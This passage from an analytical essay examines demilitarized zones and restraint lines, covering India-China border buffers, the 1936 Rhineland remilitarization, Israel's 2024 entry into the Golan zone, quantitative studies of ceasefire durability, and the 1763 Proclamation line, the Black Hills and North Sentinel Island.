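China then thinned out its forces. According to Defense News' *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border* (2026), India's defence ministry reported a "significant reduction" during 2025, with ten brigade-sized forces left near the line and another ten in training areas. The Tribune's *Trimming of Chinese forces along LAC ‘partial’ step, 50,000 still deployed* puts about 50,000 Chinese troops along the line, within 20 to 25 km of Indian positions, and about 50,000 more in training areas on the Tibetan plateau. The plateau is fairly flat, so China could bring troops back faster than India could. A column moving at 20 km/h would cover 25 km in an hour and a quarter.

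By the summer of 2026 the worst friction was at the other end of the frontier, in Arunachal Pradesh. The Hindustan Times reports several face-offs near the remote settlement of Taksing in July and August, and talks between local commanders on 6 and 7 September (*LAC situation gets 'disturbed' when Chinese troops diverge from patrolling patterns*). In New Delhi that September, China's president, Xi Jinping, argued for handling the border separately from the wider relationship. On 22 October the head of India's border police said face-offs were continuing at several places. The next day India's foreign ministry said trouble arises when Chinese forces "diverge from established patrolling patterns" (Rediff's *Chinese patrol deviations disturb border peace* (2026)).

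The ministry accused the Chinese of departing from past practice, which is easier to argue about than a line the two sides have never agreed on. But each army can describe its own past patrols in its favor. The two governments have also agreed to discuss improving their understanding of the line "in appropriate areas", some 23 years after they stopped comparing maps. In November their commanders finished nearly ten days of talks on easing tension in Arunachal before winter (Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026)).

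### What an empty strip settled, and who paid

An observer applying the 1993 agreement has to know which side of the line a soldier is on, but in a buffer he only has to see whether a soldier is there. The two armies still had to agree on where each would stop, but an army can stop at a point without conceding that the other side's claim begins there. The buffers therefore gave both governments a rule they could check without first agreeing on where the line runs, which the mapmakers had failed to settle.

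The buffer zones also seem to have kept the peace where they were set up. When soldiers fought again in December 2022, with dozens of injuries on both sides, the clash was at Yangtse in Arunachal, which had no buffer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the buffers cover a small part of a very long frontier, but they do cover several of the places where the 2020 confrontation was most dangerous.

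China gave up forward positions and patrols in these places, while India gave up longer patrols and its herders lost pasture. India also has more reason to worry about the precedent. If an army moves onto ground its neighbour patrols, and both then withdraw to create a buffer, the neighbour loses the use of that ground even though the intruder has left. Nehru saw the same problem in Zhou's offer of 1962. In Depsang, India turned down the wide buffer and held out for more than four years until its patrols could return.

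## The Rhineland and the Golan Heights: zones re-entered in plain sight

When Chinese troops moved forward in Ladakh in 2020, India sent its own troops and then negotiated for years to get its patrols back. France and Britain faced a much plainer breach in March 1936, when the German army marched into the Rhineland in daylight, and they responded with protests. Israel's army entered the UN-patrolled zone on the Golan Heights just as openly in December 2024, and its soldiers were still there a year later.

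### A promise that Germany made twice

The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany in 1919, created the Rhineland zone in three articles. Article 42 forbade Germany to keep or build fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 km of its east bank. Article 43 banned armed forces from the same area, even temporarily, as well as manoeuvres and permanent works for mobilizing an army. Under Article 44, any violation would count as a hostile act against every signatory power. Allied troops would also occupy the land west of the river for up to 15 years.

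The zone contained Cologne, Frankfurt and much of German heavy industry. A German attack on France would have had to start from well east of the Rhine, while a French army could enter the industrial region almost unopposed, as it did in 1923 in a dispute over reparations. The zone also protected Poland and Czechoslovakia, because Germany could not safely attack either of them while its western border was undefended.

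According to *Status Quo Constancy and Conventional Arms Control*, arms-control agreements often preserve the military status quo, sometimes by demilitarizing an area. The Rhineland zone was meant to preserve the status quo of 1919, when Germany had just lost the First World War.

Most Germans considered Versailles a dictated peace. The Locarno treaty of 1925 was harder to dismiss as dictated, because Germany's foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, had proposed such a pact. Germany, France and Belgium promised to respect their common borders and the demilitarized zone, and Britain and Italy guaranteed the arrangement.

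Under the guarantee, a party that alleged a breach would normally complain to the Council of the League of Nations. If the breach of the zone was "flagrant", the guarantors had to help at once, but only if they were satisfied that it was an unprovoked act of aggression and that the assembly of troops in the zone made immediate action necessary. Each guarantor could therefore see German soldiers in the zone and still decide that it had no duty to act yet.

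Allied arms inspectors left Germany in January 1927. The last occupation troops left the Rhineland on 30 June 1930, five years early. After that, France watched the zone through its consuls, attachés and spies, and an army entering it would no longer meet Allied troops. In May 1935 Hitler publicly promised to respect Locarno, including the zone, for as long as the other parties did.

### What Paris and London saw

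The French saw the preparations. During 1935 their consul general in Cologne, Jean Dobler, reported on new barracks, roads and airfields. Their ambassador in Berlin, André François-Poncet, warned that Hitler would use France's new pact with the Soviet Union as an excuse to send troops in. The lower house of the French parliament approved that pact on 27 February 1936.

On Saturday 7 March, Germany's foreign minister told the ambassadors of the other Locarno powers that his government no longer considered itself bound by the treaty. About 22,000 soldiers marched into the zone, and some 14,000 armed police already stationed there joined the army. Only three battalions, roughly 3,000 men, continued across the Rhine towards the French and Belgian borders, and crowds in Cologne cheered them.

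At noon Hitler announced the move in parliament and offered his neighbours 25-year non-aggression pacts. He also proposed a new demilitarized zone, equal on both sides of the border. This would have required France to give up the Maginot Line, the belt of forts it had spent years building.

French officials knew about the breach the same morning but badly overestimated its size. The general staff put German strength in the zone at nearly 300,000 by counting party militias and labour corps as soldiers.

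### Why nobody marched

Germany argued that the Franco-Soviet pact had already broken Locarno. France denied this and had offered to let the international court in The Hague decide.

General Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, had no force ready for a limited expedition and insisted that any serious operation would require general mobilization. France had a caretaker government, with elections seven weeks away. Its ministers had decided before German troops marched in that France would not act alone.

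The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, had suggested in February that Britain and France give up the zone in negotiations while they could still get something in return. Many British people saw the march as Germans moving soldiers around their own country. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, told the French foreign minister that Britain could not accept even a small risk of war. Italy, the other guarantor, had invaded Ethiopia and was under League sanctions that Britain and France had supported.

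On 19 March the League's Council found that Germany had broken its obligations. No government imposed a penalty.

Hitler later said that he would have had to retreat in humiliation if the French had marched. Historians disagree about whether he was right, partly because the forward battalions' orders seem to have allowed them to fight as they withdrew rather than flee immediately. The French generals believed the German force was several times its real size, so they had less reason than Hitler to expect an easy French success.

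France had ample warning, since Germany did not attack it until 10 May 1940, four years and two months after entering the Rhineland. But responding became harder throughout that period because Germany was rearming and fortifying its western border. By the time Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, France no longer had an open route into western Germany.

### After detection

In January 1961, when American experts were arguing about whether instruments could detect a secret Soviet nuclear test, the strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that a government tempted to cheat is deterred only if it expects to lose more from the other side's response than it gains from cheating. Detection makes a response possible, but a country that signs an agreement also has to ask whether it will be politically and militarily able to respond.

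A simple calculation makes the distinction clear. Let d be the chance that the others detect a breach, r the chance that they respond once they have detected it, L what a response costs the violator and G what the violator gains. For a violator that keeps its gain either way, a breach does not pay if

d × r × L > G.

In the Rhineland, the probability of detecting a breach (d) was close to 1, but the probability of responding to a detected breach (r) was low. If r is 0.1, perfect detection deters no better than a system that detects one breach in ten and always responds. Raising d from 0.9 to 1 increases the expected penalty by a ninth, while raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles it.

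The same correction applies to Coe and Vaynman's inequality, which assumes that a detected breach ends the deal. In the earlier example, where a period of cheating had a 30% chance of success, the watcher had to detect about 78% of breaches, so even perfect monitoring would fall short if the watcher ignored half the breaches it detected.

Governments have several reasons to leave a breach unanswered. A response may be expensive while the breach seems small, as when a few battalions entered German cities. Democratic leaders who admit that a treaty has failed may have to ask voters for money and soldiers. Baldwin told Parliament in November 1936 that he would certainly have lost an election had he campaigned on rearmament a few years earlier. When a treaty has several guarantors, each can wait for another to act first, which is roughly what France and Britain did.

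Negotiators can raise r somewhat by deciding in advance who will judge a breach and what will follow. The Minsk agreements, which were supposed to end the first phase of the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2014 and 2015, settled neither question. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) points out that international monitors recorded violations but had no mandate to attribute responsibility for them. The agreements also included no sanctions for non-compliance. The paper recommends that any future ceasefire include ways to identify and punish violations. Locarno named guarantors but let them decide whether the case was urgent.

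### The zone on the Golan

The Golan Heights are a plateau that overlooks both northern Israel and the road to Damascus. Israel captured most of the plateau from Syria in 1967 and took more land in the war of October 1973. Under the disengagement agreement of 31 May 1974, which Henry Kissinger mediated, Israel withdrew from the land it had taken in 1973 and from the ruined town of Quneitra.

Israel and Syria created an "area of separation" about 75 km long, up to 10 km wide in the middle and a few hundred metres wide in the south. Israeli forces had to stay west of it and Syrian forces east of it. The land inside remained under Syrian civil administration, and Syrian villagers lived there. The Security Council set up a lightly armed force of about 1,250 soldiers, the UN Disengagement Observer Force (UNDOF), to keep other military forces out.

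Limited-force zones lay on each side and became less restrictive with distance. In the first 10 km, each army could have up to 6,000 troops, 75 tanks and 36 short-range guns. Between 10 and 20 km, it could have up to 450 tanks. Anti-aircraft missiles had to stay at least 25 km back. UN observers inspected these areas every two weeks.

The zone stayed quiet for nearly four decades, even in 1982, when Israeli and Syrian forces fought each other in Lebanon. During the Syrian civil war, both rebels and government troops entered the zone. In August 2014 fighters from the Nusra Front, then al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, captured 45 Fijian peacekeepers and held them for two weeks. UNDOF moved most of its people to the Israeli side. A first group went back in November 2016, and UNDOF reoccupied more of its old positions after the Syrian government recovered the area in 2018.

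In November 2024, before the Syrian government fell, UNDOF also reported severe violations by Israel. Israeli crews were digging a trench and building a road along the western edge of the area of separation, and had taken machinery and soldiers into it.

### When one side's army disappeared

On 8 December 2024 President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia, and his soldiers abandoned their positions near the zone. Israeli troops moved into the zone and also took the Syrian summit of Mount Hermon, the highest point in the area. Over the next two days, Israeli aircraft carried out several hundred strikes across Syria and destroyed most of the country's heavy weapons.

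Prime Minister Netanyahu said that the 1974 agreement had collapsed because the Syrian soldiers had left. He called the deployment a temporary defensive measure until Israel found a suitable arrangement. Israel mainly feared that armed groups would reach the fence, and it had some grounds to, because gunmen had attacked a UN position in the zone the day before. Hamas's attack from Gaza in October 2023 had also made Israelis much less willing to rely on a fence.

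The UN said that the agreement remained in force and that Israel was violating it, because only UN troops were allowed in the area. Syria's new leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, told UN mediators and foreign visitors that his government would honour the agreement. He argued that Israel's stated reason for being there no longer applied, since Iran's forces and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had left Syria, and he invited UN peacekeepers back into the zone.

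Israel stayed and expanded its aims. In January 2025 its defence minister said that troops would remain on Mount Hermon indefinitely. In February Netanyahu demanded that the new Syrian government keep its forces out of all territory south of Damascus. By then the Israeli army was building about ten posts, most of them inside the area of separation. In July Israel bombed the defence ministry in Damascus during fighting between government forces and the Druze, a religious minority that Israel said it was protecting.

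The two governments nevertheless held American-mediated talks on a new security agreement. The talks nearly succeeded in September 2025 but then stalled. On 28 November Israeli soldiers raided Beit Jinn, a village east of the zone, to arrest men they accused of planning attacks. Residents fought back, six Israeli soldiers were wounded, and Syria reported 13 people killed. In January 2026, after talks in Paris, Israel and Syria agreed to set up an American-supervised communication channel to share intelligence and reduce military tension. Syria still demanded that Israel return to the 1974 lines.

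UN peacekeepers left Sinai in 1967 because a functioning government told them to. In December 2024 the peacekeepers on the Golan stayed, but the Syrian government, which had helped make the zone work, was gone. It had been expected to keep its own army out, stop other armed men from entering from the east, and answer complaints. Only the first of these conditions was still met, because the army had dissolved. Israel could still see whether Syrian tanks were in the zone, but this was no longer the evidence it most needed, because the people it feared were not party to the agreement.

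This gives Israel a fair argument for its first few days there. UNDOF could report armed groups but had failed to stop them in 2014. The argument weakened once a new government took over and offered to keep the agreement. A change of government does not normally cancel a state's treaties, and Israel also went well beyond replacing absent Syrian guards when it demanded a much larger demilitarized region, all of it on Syria's side.

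As in 1936, the answer to Iklé's question about what follows detection was that no one forced the violator to leave. UN soldiers watched the breach from inside the zone, and Israel announced it on television. Syria was too weak to respond, and the United States, the only outside power that could have made Israel leave, treated the deployment as temporary and kept mediating.

A clause for this situation in the 1974 agreement might have limited the damage. If one government lost control of its side, the clause could have allowed the other to enter for, say, 30 days, with UN observers alongside its troops and a Security Council vote on any extension. Israel might well have stayed anyway, but other governments would at least have known on what date a defensible precaution became a breach.

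### Counting the zones that held

People remember the Rhineland because the zone failed. Judging demilitarized zones by their best-known failures would underrate them, just as judging flying by a list of plane crashes would underrate its safety. A fair test has to include wars that ended and did not start again, and wars that ended without a zone.

The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna built such a test in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), using 48 ceasefires reached between 1946 and 1997 to study how long peace lasted after wars between states. Each ceasefire is between two states, so one war can supply several. She found that stronger agreements went with longer peace, and that demilitarized zones were among the measures that mattered, along with peacekeepers, explicit guarantees by outsiders and joint commissions for settling disputes. Kane (2019), in *Peace Agreement Provisions and the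 Durability of Peace*, groups buffer zones with limits on arms and troops as measures that regulate activities likely to cause tension.

Her method, hazard analysis, estimates the risk that war will resume at a given moment if peace has lasted until then. She reports results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a feature doubles the risk, and 0.75 means that it cuts the risk by a quarter. The analysis can include cases in which war has not resumed, because the analyst knows that peace lasted at least until the data end.

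Fortna had to consider that agreements might merely reflect how likely peace was anyway. Two states that are tired of fighting may find it easy to sign a strong agreement, which would then seem to have caused a peace that came from their exhaustion. But states may also take the most trouble over an agreement when they expect another war, which would make strong agreements look less effective than they are. She addressed this mainly by controlling for conditions that make peace easier or harder, including how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and how evenly matched the two sides were.

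In *Peace Time*, her book on the same subject, Fortna concludes that states usually make stronger agreements when peace is hardest to keep. If so, the unadjusted figures understate the benefit of strong agreements.

*Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna, 2004), her related study, shows how much this can matter. After controlling for differences such as how the war ended, Fortna found that the presence of peacekeepers was associated with a drop of more than 85% in the risk of another war. Without those controls, peacekeepers look harmful, since war resumed in over half of the cases with them and only a fifth of those without. Peacekeepers went disproportionately to wars that ended in a draw, which are less stable than clear victories, and none went to the three cases in which the winner eliminated the loser or replaced its government.

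That estimate is for the effect of peacekeepers, who often patrol demilitarized zones, and not for the effect of the zones themselves. Suppose that without peacekeepers war resumes at a steady rate of 0.05 a year. The chance of 20 years of peace is then e^(−0.05 × 20), or about 37%. If peacekeepers cut that rate by 85%, the chance rises to about 86%.

### The critics

In 2005, Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen challenged this emphasis on the mechanisms in agreements. They argued that peace lasts when both sides think another war would get them no better terms. Getting the terms right may therefore matter more than any penalties or monitoring in the agreement. In their data, ceasefires that outsiders had pressed on the belligerents were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer when one side had consistently won the battles, because both sides could tell roughly how another war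 would go.

*Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2019) notes that some studies find that outside pressure shortens peace and others find no effect, and suggests that the effect depends on how costly the pressure was.

*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) challenged this finding more directly. It extended Fortna's data to cover 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the winner had replaced the loser's government. That effect faded over time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. This plausibly explains why Germany fought again after 1918 and not after 1945, though few belligerents are able to replace an enemy's government.

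Chiba (2015), in *Do Stronger Cease-fire Agreements Keep Peace Longer after War?*, examined the same period and estimated that stronger agreements do stabilize peace, a result closer to Fortna's. He estimated the strength of agreements and the length of peace together, to allow for hidden factors that might influence both. He also let the effect of an agreement change over time. Right after a war, the former enemies roughly agree on who would win another, so the agreement has little effect. It begins to matter if later events upset that shared expectation. The earlier null result may therefore have come partly from averaging years in which agreements mattered with years in which they did not.

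The disagreement is more about whole agreements than about zones. An index of strength combines demilitarized zones with peacekeepers, guarantees, commissions and many other measures, so the overall effect could be weak even if the zone was useful and other clauses were not. A zone could also be credited with an effect that came from the soldiers patrolling it.

### What the numbers can say about cause

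War resumed in 21 of Fortna's 48 cases. Her peacekeeping study controls for about ten other features, which leaves roughly two renewed wars for each. Nineteen of the 48 cases come from the Arab-Israeli conflict and are not independent of each other. Fortna adjusts her margins of error for this and includes a separate control for the Middle East, but the sample is still small, and coding a few cases differently could change the estimates considerably.

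She also acknowledges that her two-step method is a clumsy substitute for jointly modelling whether peacekeepers go in and how long peace lasts. To do that, she would have needed something that affects whether peacekeepers go in but has no other connection with whether peace lasts, and nearly everything that influences the first probably influences the second. Chiba's joint model deals with part of this problem, but it relies on assumptions about how the hidden factors are related.

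These studies bear on whether countries with such agreements go to war less often, which is arguably the more important question, but they do not give the odds that a zone will stay empty. Fortna counts a failure when the same two states fight another full-scale war. By that rule, the fighting in Lebanon in 1982 ended the peace of 1974 between Israel and Syria, although the Golan zone was working. The German march of March 1936 would not count, since nobody fought, and neither would Israel's entry into the Golan zone in December 2024.

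Fortna argues that a state only waiting for a chance to attack will be less willing to accept intrusive peacekeepers, so consenting to them is a credible signal of peaceful intentions. The same argument could apply to a zone that would slow an attacker. If so, some of the longer peace may come from the intentions that led a state to accept the zone, and imposing an identical zone on an unwilling state would achieve less. The control variables cannot measure these intentions.

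This makes the estimates hard to use for a government deciding whether to demand a zone. It is more encouraging for a neighbour trying to judge good faith, since accepting a zone can be good evidence of that even if the zone prevents nothing. But the evidence becomes outdated. Stresemann's offer in 1925 was a reasonable guide to his own government's intentions, but he died in 1929, and France could infer very little from the offer about Hitler's intentions.

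## When a much stronger party draws a line against itself

France had an army in March 1936 and chose not to use it. In the next three cases, the people behind the lines were the weaker party, meaning they could not stop a breach. The governments they faced could have taken their land by force with acceptable losses, but each ordered its own people to stay out. Each order lasted only as long as somebody on the stronger side wanted to keep it.

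### The Appalachian line of 1763

In February 1763 Britain took over France's claim to the land between the Appalachian mountains and the Mississippi, without the agreement of the Native nations who lived there. That spring several of them, including the Ottawa under Pontiac, attacked the British forts in the region and captured eight. On 7 October George III closed the land to his own colonists.

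*The Royal Proclamation of 1763*, reproduced by Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada, barred colonial governors from granting land beyond the sources of the rivers that flow into the Atlantic. Colonists could not buy land or settle there, and those already living there had to leave at once. Only the Crown could buy land from Native people, and only at a public meeting. Traders with a licence could still cross the line.

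The king called this policy both just and essential to his interest. Britain's debt had nearly doubled during the war with France, and another war on the frontier would add to it. Ministers also preferred colonists to stay near the coast, where they would buy British goods and be easier to govern. The king openly offered restraint as proof of good faith, banning private land deals, many of which had been fraudulent, so that "the Indians may be convinced of Our Justice".

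The line suited this purpose fairly well. A watershed is conspicuous in Schelling's sense, since a traveller can find it by checking which way the streams run. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Proclamation of 1763* notes that the western edge of the reserved land was not specifically described, but this hardly mattered when the settlers came from the east. Native people could easily see a settler's cabin or cleared field. The wording was weaker, because the ban applied only "for the present, and until Our further Pleasure be known", and the king could license exceptions whenever he liked.

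Britain tried to enforce the line. In 1766 and 1767 soldiers from Fort Pitt (now Pittsburgh) ordered settlers out of the valleys to the south and burned some of their cabins, but the settlers came back. In 1768 Pennsylvania made it a capital crime to stay on land the colony had not bought, and most of the settlers stayed anyway. The army had too few men to guard a mountain range, and it was trying to evict people whom its government would later need as taxpayers and militiamen.

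Wealthier colonists also expected the ban to lapse. George Washington, who speculated in western land, wrote privately in 1767 that he saw it as a temporary way to calm the Indians. He asked an associate to find good tracts for him beyond the line before others claimed them.

London then used its own rule about purchases to move the line. At Fort Stanwix in 1768, the king's agent Sir William Johnson bought a vast area south of the Ohio River from the Iroquois, more than his instructions allowed. The Shawnee hunted there and had not agreed to sell. In 1772 the army left Fort Pitt to save money, and two years later Virginia's governor went to war with the Shawnee over the land.

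The American Battlefield Trust's *Royal Proclamation of 1763* describes the Proclamation as the first in a series of British measures that contributed to the break with the colonies. To keep its promise to the Native nations, Britain had to quarrel with voters and investors in Virginia and Pennsylvania, who eventually set up their own government. In the Golan case, the weaker party's government collapsed in 2024, whereas in America the government that had drawn the line lost control of the people it was meant to restrain. In 1783 Britain recognized American ownership of the land as far as the Mississippi in a treaty that did not mention the nations who lived there.

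The rule on purchases lasted much longer in the colonies that stayed British. It became a basis for treaty-making in Canada, and the Canadian constitution of 1982 refers to the Proclamation.

### The Black Hills, 1868 to 1877

A century later the United States made a firmer promise. The Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, fought the army in 1866 and 1867 over a road to the Montana goldfields, and the government decided the road was not worth the war. In the treaty of April 1868, reproduced in Oklahoma State University's *Treaty with the Sioux*, it agreed to close the road and abandon the forts guarding it. The Lakota had won the line partly by force, although they were later too weak to defend it.

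The treaty set aside a reservation covering what is now South Dakota west of the Missouri River, including the Black Hills. Nobody except authorized officials could "pass over, settle upon, or reside in" it. A larger area to the west and north was closed to white settlers, and the Lakota could hunt there. Any sale of reservation land needed the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men.

The treaty also had a procedure for breaches. If "bad men among the whites" wronged the Indians, the United States would arrest and punish them once the government's agent on the reservation had received proof. The agent sent his findings to the Commissioner of Indian Affairs in Washington, whose decision was binding unless the interior secretary changed it. The Lakota could present evidence, but only United States officials could rule on it.

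In July 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led a thousand men into the Black Hills, officially to find a site for a fort. Smithsonian magazine's *Ulysses S. Grant Launched an Illegal War Against the Plains Indians* describes that mission as lawful, because the 1868 treaty let officials enter on government business. But Custer also brought two prospectors, who found gold. The Lakota thought the whole expedition broke the treaty, and a chief called Fast Bear later called its route "that thieves' road". A man of the same name had signed the treaty.

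The United States was in an economic depression, and within a year more than a thousand miners had arrived. At first the army tried to keep them out. In September 1874 General Philip Sheridan ordered Alfred Terry to use force against prospectors. He also announced that he would gladly support settlement if Congress extinguished the Lakota's rights, and local newspapers printed the instructions. General George Crook evicted many miners in July 1875, but advised them to record their claims first so they would still hold them when the country opened.

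A commission then offered $6 million for the hills or $400,000 a year to lease them. The chiefs wanted at least $70 million. On 3 November 1875, after the talks had failed, President Ulysses Grant met a few generals and officials at the White House and decided that the army would leave the ban on mining in place but no longer enforce it. Sheridan passed this on to Terry six days later in a confidential letter.

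Anyone who checked the official rule that winter would have found it unchanged. The Lakota could see more miners arriving but could not see the order to let them in. Two days before the meeting, Grant had assured a group of New York pastors that he would never give up his policy of peace with the Indians.

Grant's stated reason was that resisting the miners only made them keener. In May he had also told Lakota chiefs that he could not stop the miners, which Smithsonian magazine accepts because the army was so small. But a lack of troops does not explain why, in December, his officials ordered the Lakota living in the hunting grounds to report to the reservation by 31 January or face the army, when snow made the journey impossible. The Supreme Court later called the reasons for this order "not entirely clear". Smithsonian magazine argues, from Sheridan's letters and the diary of Crook's aide,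 that Grant wanted a war because he thought these bands were stopping the reservation chiefs from selling. The diary is second-hand, since the aide wrote down what Crook had told him, but it fits the timing of the orders well.

The Lakota and their Cheyenne allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but lost the war within a year. In August 1876 Congress cut off food for the reservation until the Lakota gave up the hills. The ABA Journal's *Aug. 15, 1876* calls this the "Sell or Starve" Act. A new commission brought a finished agreement and collected signatures from 10% of the adult men, although the treaty required 75%. Congress enacted the agreement anyway on 28 February 1877 and took more than seven million acres.

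The Lakota could detect all of this without inspectors. They had two years and seven months to respond between Custer's expedition and the seizure, and they protested in Washington, refused to sell and finally fought. Unlike the guarantors of the Rhineland, who saw the breach and did not respond, the Lakota did what they could, but the most they could make the United States lose was less than it stood to gain from a goldfield.

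### A century in the courts

The Lakota could not sue over the treaty until Congress passed a special law in 1920. They filed a claim in 1923 and lost in 1942. They tried again before a new claims commission, which eventually ruled in their favour. In 1975 the Court of Claims called the affair a "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings", but it refused to award interest because it considered the matter settled by the 1942 decision. Congress passed another law in 1978 to let the court look at the merits afresh.

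The case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, and in 1980 the justices ruled eight to one for the Sioux. They held, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that Congress had taken the Black Hills without paying for them, as the Constitution requires. The government pointed out that it had spent at least $43 million on rations for the Sioux. The justices replied that the test was whether Congress had tried in 1877 to give the land's full value, and they found no sign that it had.

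The award was $17.1 million, the value of the hills in 1877, plus 5% interest for each year since. Simple interest over 103 years comes to $88 million, for a total of about $105 million. The court did not return any land. The Sioux want the hills back and have refused the money. It has grown to more than $2 billion, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*.

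A penalty this late could hardly have deterred anyone. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $105 million payable in 1980 was worth about $690,000 in 1877, or 4% of the value of the hills. Even that overstates the deterrent, because nobody in 1877 could know that Congress would let the Sioux sue, and everyone who made the decision would be dead by 1980.

### North Sentinel Island

India drew its line around the Sentinelese, who have never signed any agreement and probably do not know the line exists. They live by hunting, fishing and gathering on a forested island of about 60 km² in the Bay of Bengal, about two hours by boat from the main Andaman Islands. Estimates of their number range from about 50 to 150. Outsiders do not know what they call themselves.

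Indian law has protected the islands' tribes since The Andaman and Nicobar Gazette's *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956*. All of North Sentinel and the sea within 5 km of its high-water mark are now a tribal reserve, according to a government statement reprinted in TNPSC Thervupettagam's *Measures for the protection of Sentinelese tribe*. Outlook Business' *American Arrested for Trespassing on North Sentinel Island* gives the limit as five nautical miles (9.3 km), but the official figure is more reliable. The coast guard and marine police patrol a ring of sea covering somewhat over 200 km².

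Starting in 1967, Indian officials landed on the island every few years with gifts, and in 1991 islanders came out to the boats and took coconuts from the visitors' hands. India gave up these regular trips in the mid-1990s. Friendly visits had exposed other Andaman peoples to diseases they had no resistance to, and Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, says some populations fell by as much as 99%. The Sentinelese also had reason to be cautious, because in 1880 a British expedition carried off an elderly couple and four children, and the couple soon died.

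The current policy is "eyes on, hands off". Officials watch the island from a distance and leave its people alone, even when they kill someone. In 2018 the American missionary John Allen Chau paid fishermen to take him there illegally, and the islanders killed him with arrows. The police arrested people who had helped him but did not land to recover his body or arrest his killers. Earlier that year India had dropped a separate permit rule for foreigners visiting the island, and Journals of India's *Sentinelese Tribe* reports that India restored the rule after Chau's death.

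On 29 March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, crossed the reserve in a small boat, which takes only 15 minutes at 20 km/h. *The right not to appear* (González Senosiain, 2026) recounts that he blew a whistle offshore for about an hour, then spent a few minutes on the beach filming himself and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. The police arrested him two days later.

Polyakov pleaded guilty. He served 25 days in prison, paid a fine of 15,000 rupees (about €150) and was then deported, according to Boursorama's *Inde* (2026). This was a minor penalty for a man who wanted to become famous on YouTube, and a light one under the Regulation, which carries a maximum of three years in prison according to a notice in the local newspaper Andaman Sheekha. In February 2026 the police caught two fishermen in the closed waters, and the islands' police chief admits in Arab News' *Encroaching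 world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe* that his officers cannot prevent every incident.

### Why India has kept its distance

Individuals have crossed the line, but the Indian state has largely kept to it since it gave up the gift-giving trips. The main reason is probably that India would gain very little from the island. It has no natural harbour, a reef surrounds it, and nobody has found anything there worth mining. Antarctica's low value has similarly helped keep it peaceful.

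A nearby case supports this explanation. The 1956 Regulation also protects the Jarawa, who live in the forests of the main Andaman Islands. The government built a trunk road through their reserve, and tourists began driving along it hoping to see them. In 2002 India's Supreme Court ordered the part inside the reserve closed, but the local administration kept it open because the towns further north depended on it. Andaman Sheekha's notice asks travel agents to encourage tourists to go by sea instead. The Jarawa have had the same law as the Sentinelese, plus a favourable court ruling, but much less protection in practice, apparently because other people wanted to use their land.

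The law still matters on North Sentinel because it lets the police arrest a trespasser before he hurts anyone. It also gives officials who favour leaving the island alone a rule to cite. A minister who wanted a resort there would have to change the rule publicly, and anthropologists, journalists and campaigners would object.

Those objectors make up most of the outside opinion that restrains India. They partly fill the role of a treaty partner, since the Sentinelese cannot complain to anyone. Survival International follows more than ten social media accounts that post about isolated peoples and have over 40 million followers combined, according to Diena.lt's *Influenceriai taikosi į izoliuotas gentis*. But international attention can also work against the island's isolation, since its fame attracted Polyakov.

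Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who visited the island on official missions between 1986 and 2004, thinks that India can no longer keep outsiders away and should protect the Sentinelese by making organized contact with them. He told AFP that anyone who imagines they are still cut off from the world is living in "a fool's paradise." Survival International replies that the Sentinelese have made clear that they refuse contact. Polyakov's hour offshore is good evidence that Justin is right about the patrols. But organized contact would expose the islanders to the infections that the patrols are meant to keep away, and India has not yet tried longer prison sentences or closer surveillance.

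The island could also lose its protection if it became more valuable, as the Black Hills did when gold was found there. India has started building a port, an airport and housing on Great Nicobar, at the other end of the archipelago, which will bring in more residents and tourists. In Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), the researcher Manish Chandi lists such projects and illegal fishing among the threats to the islands' tribes. The government's Anthropological Survey has warned that commercial or strategic use of North Sentinel would be the end of its people, according to Officers Pulse's *Sentinel Island*.

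### Restraint that depends on politics at home

Three cases are too few to estimate the odds. Britain, the United States and India were also all divided societies, in which some people wanted to keep the promise and others wanted the land, and another strong party might not be divided in this way.

These divisions sometimes protected the weaker side. General William Sherman, who commanded the US Army, had signed the 1868 treaty and had complained to Grant about gold-seekers who ignored treaties. Grant left him out of the meeting in November 1875 and kept its result secret, which suggests that Grant thought opponents at home could make trouble for him. George Manypenny, who led the commission that brought the 1876 agreement to the Sioux, afterwards blamed the White House for starting the war. A century later, judges and members of Congress obtained compensation that the Sioux could never have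 forced the government to pay.

The same divisions produced most of the breaches. Settlers built the cabins beyond the Appalachians in defiance of the king, and the first miners in the Black Hills were civilians defying the army. These were small seizures of the kind Altman studies, but private citizens made them against their own government's orders. They usually got away with it, because ministers found it harder to evict them year after year than to change the rule.

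Divided societies are also bad at keeping secrets. In 1874, newspapers reported Sheridan's mixed feelings about the treaty. Five days after Grant's secret meeting, a reporter for the Chicago *Inter Ocean* wrote that the government would probably hand the free-roaming bands over to the army. A senior officer dismissed talk of war as "an idle fancy of a diseased brain", and the reporter dropped the story.

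A stronger party that acted as one would have no settlers to drag it across the line, so it might keep a promise far more exactly than George III did. But it would also have no Sherman to exclude and no court to reopen the case, and it might show no sign of having changed its mind until it acted.

When its opponent is divided, the weaker party can at least watch the people who enforce the line as well as the line itself. In the autumn of 1875 Grant gave the Interior Department, which ran Indian affairs, to Zachariah Chandler, a former senator known for his hard-line views on the West. An attentive observer could learn more about the future of the Black Hills from this public appointment than from the ban on mining, because Grant left the ban in place throughout.

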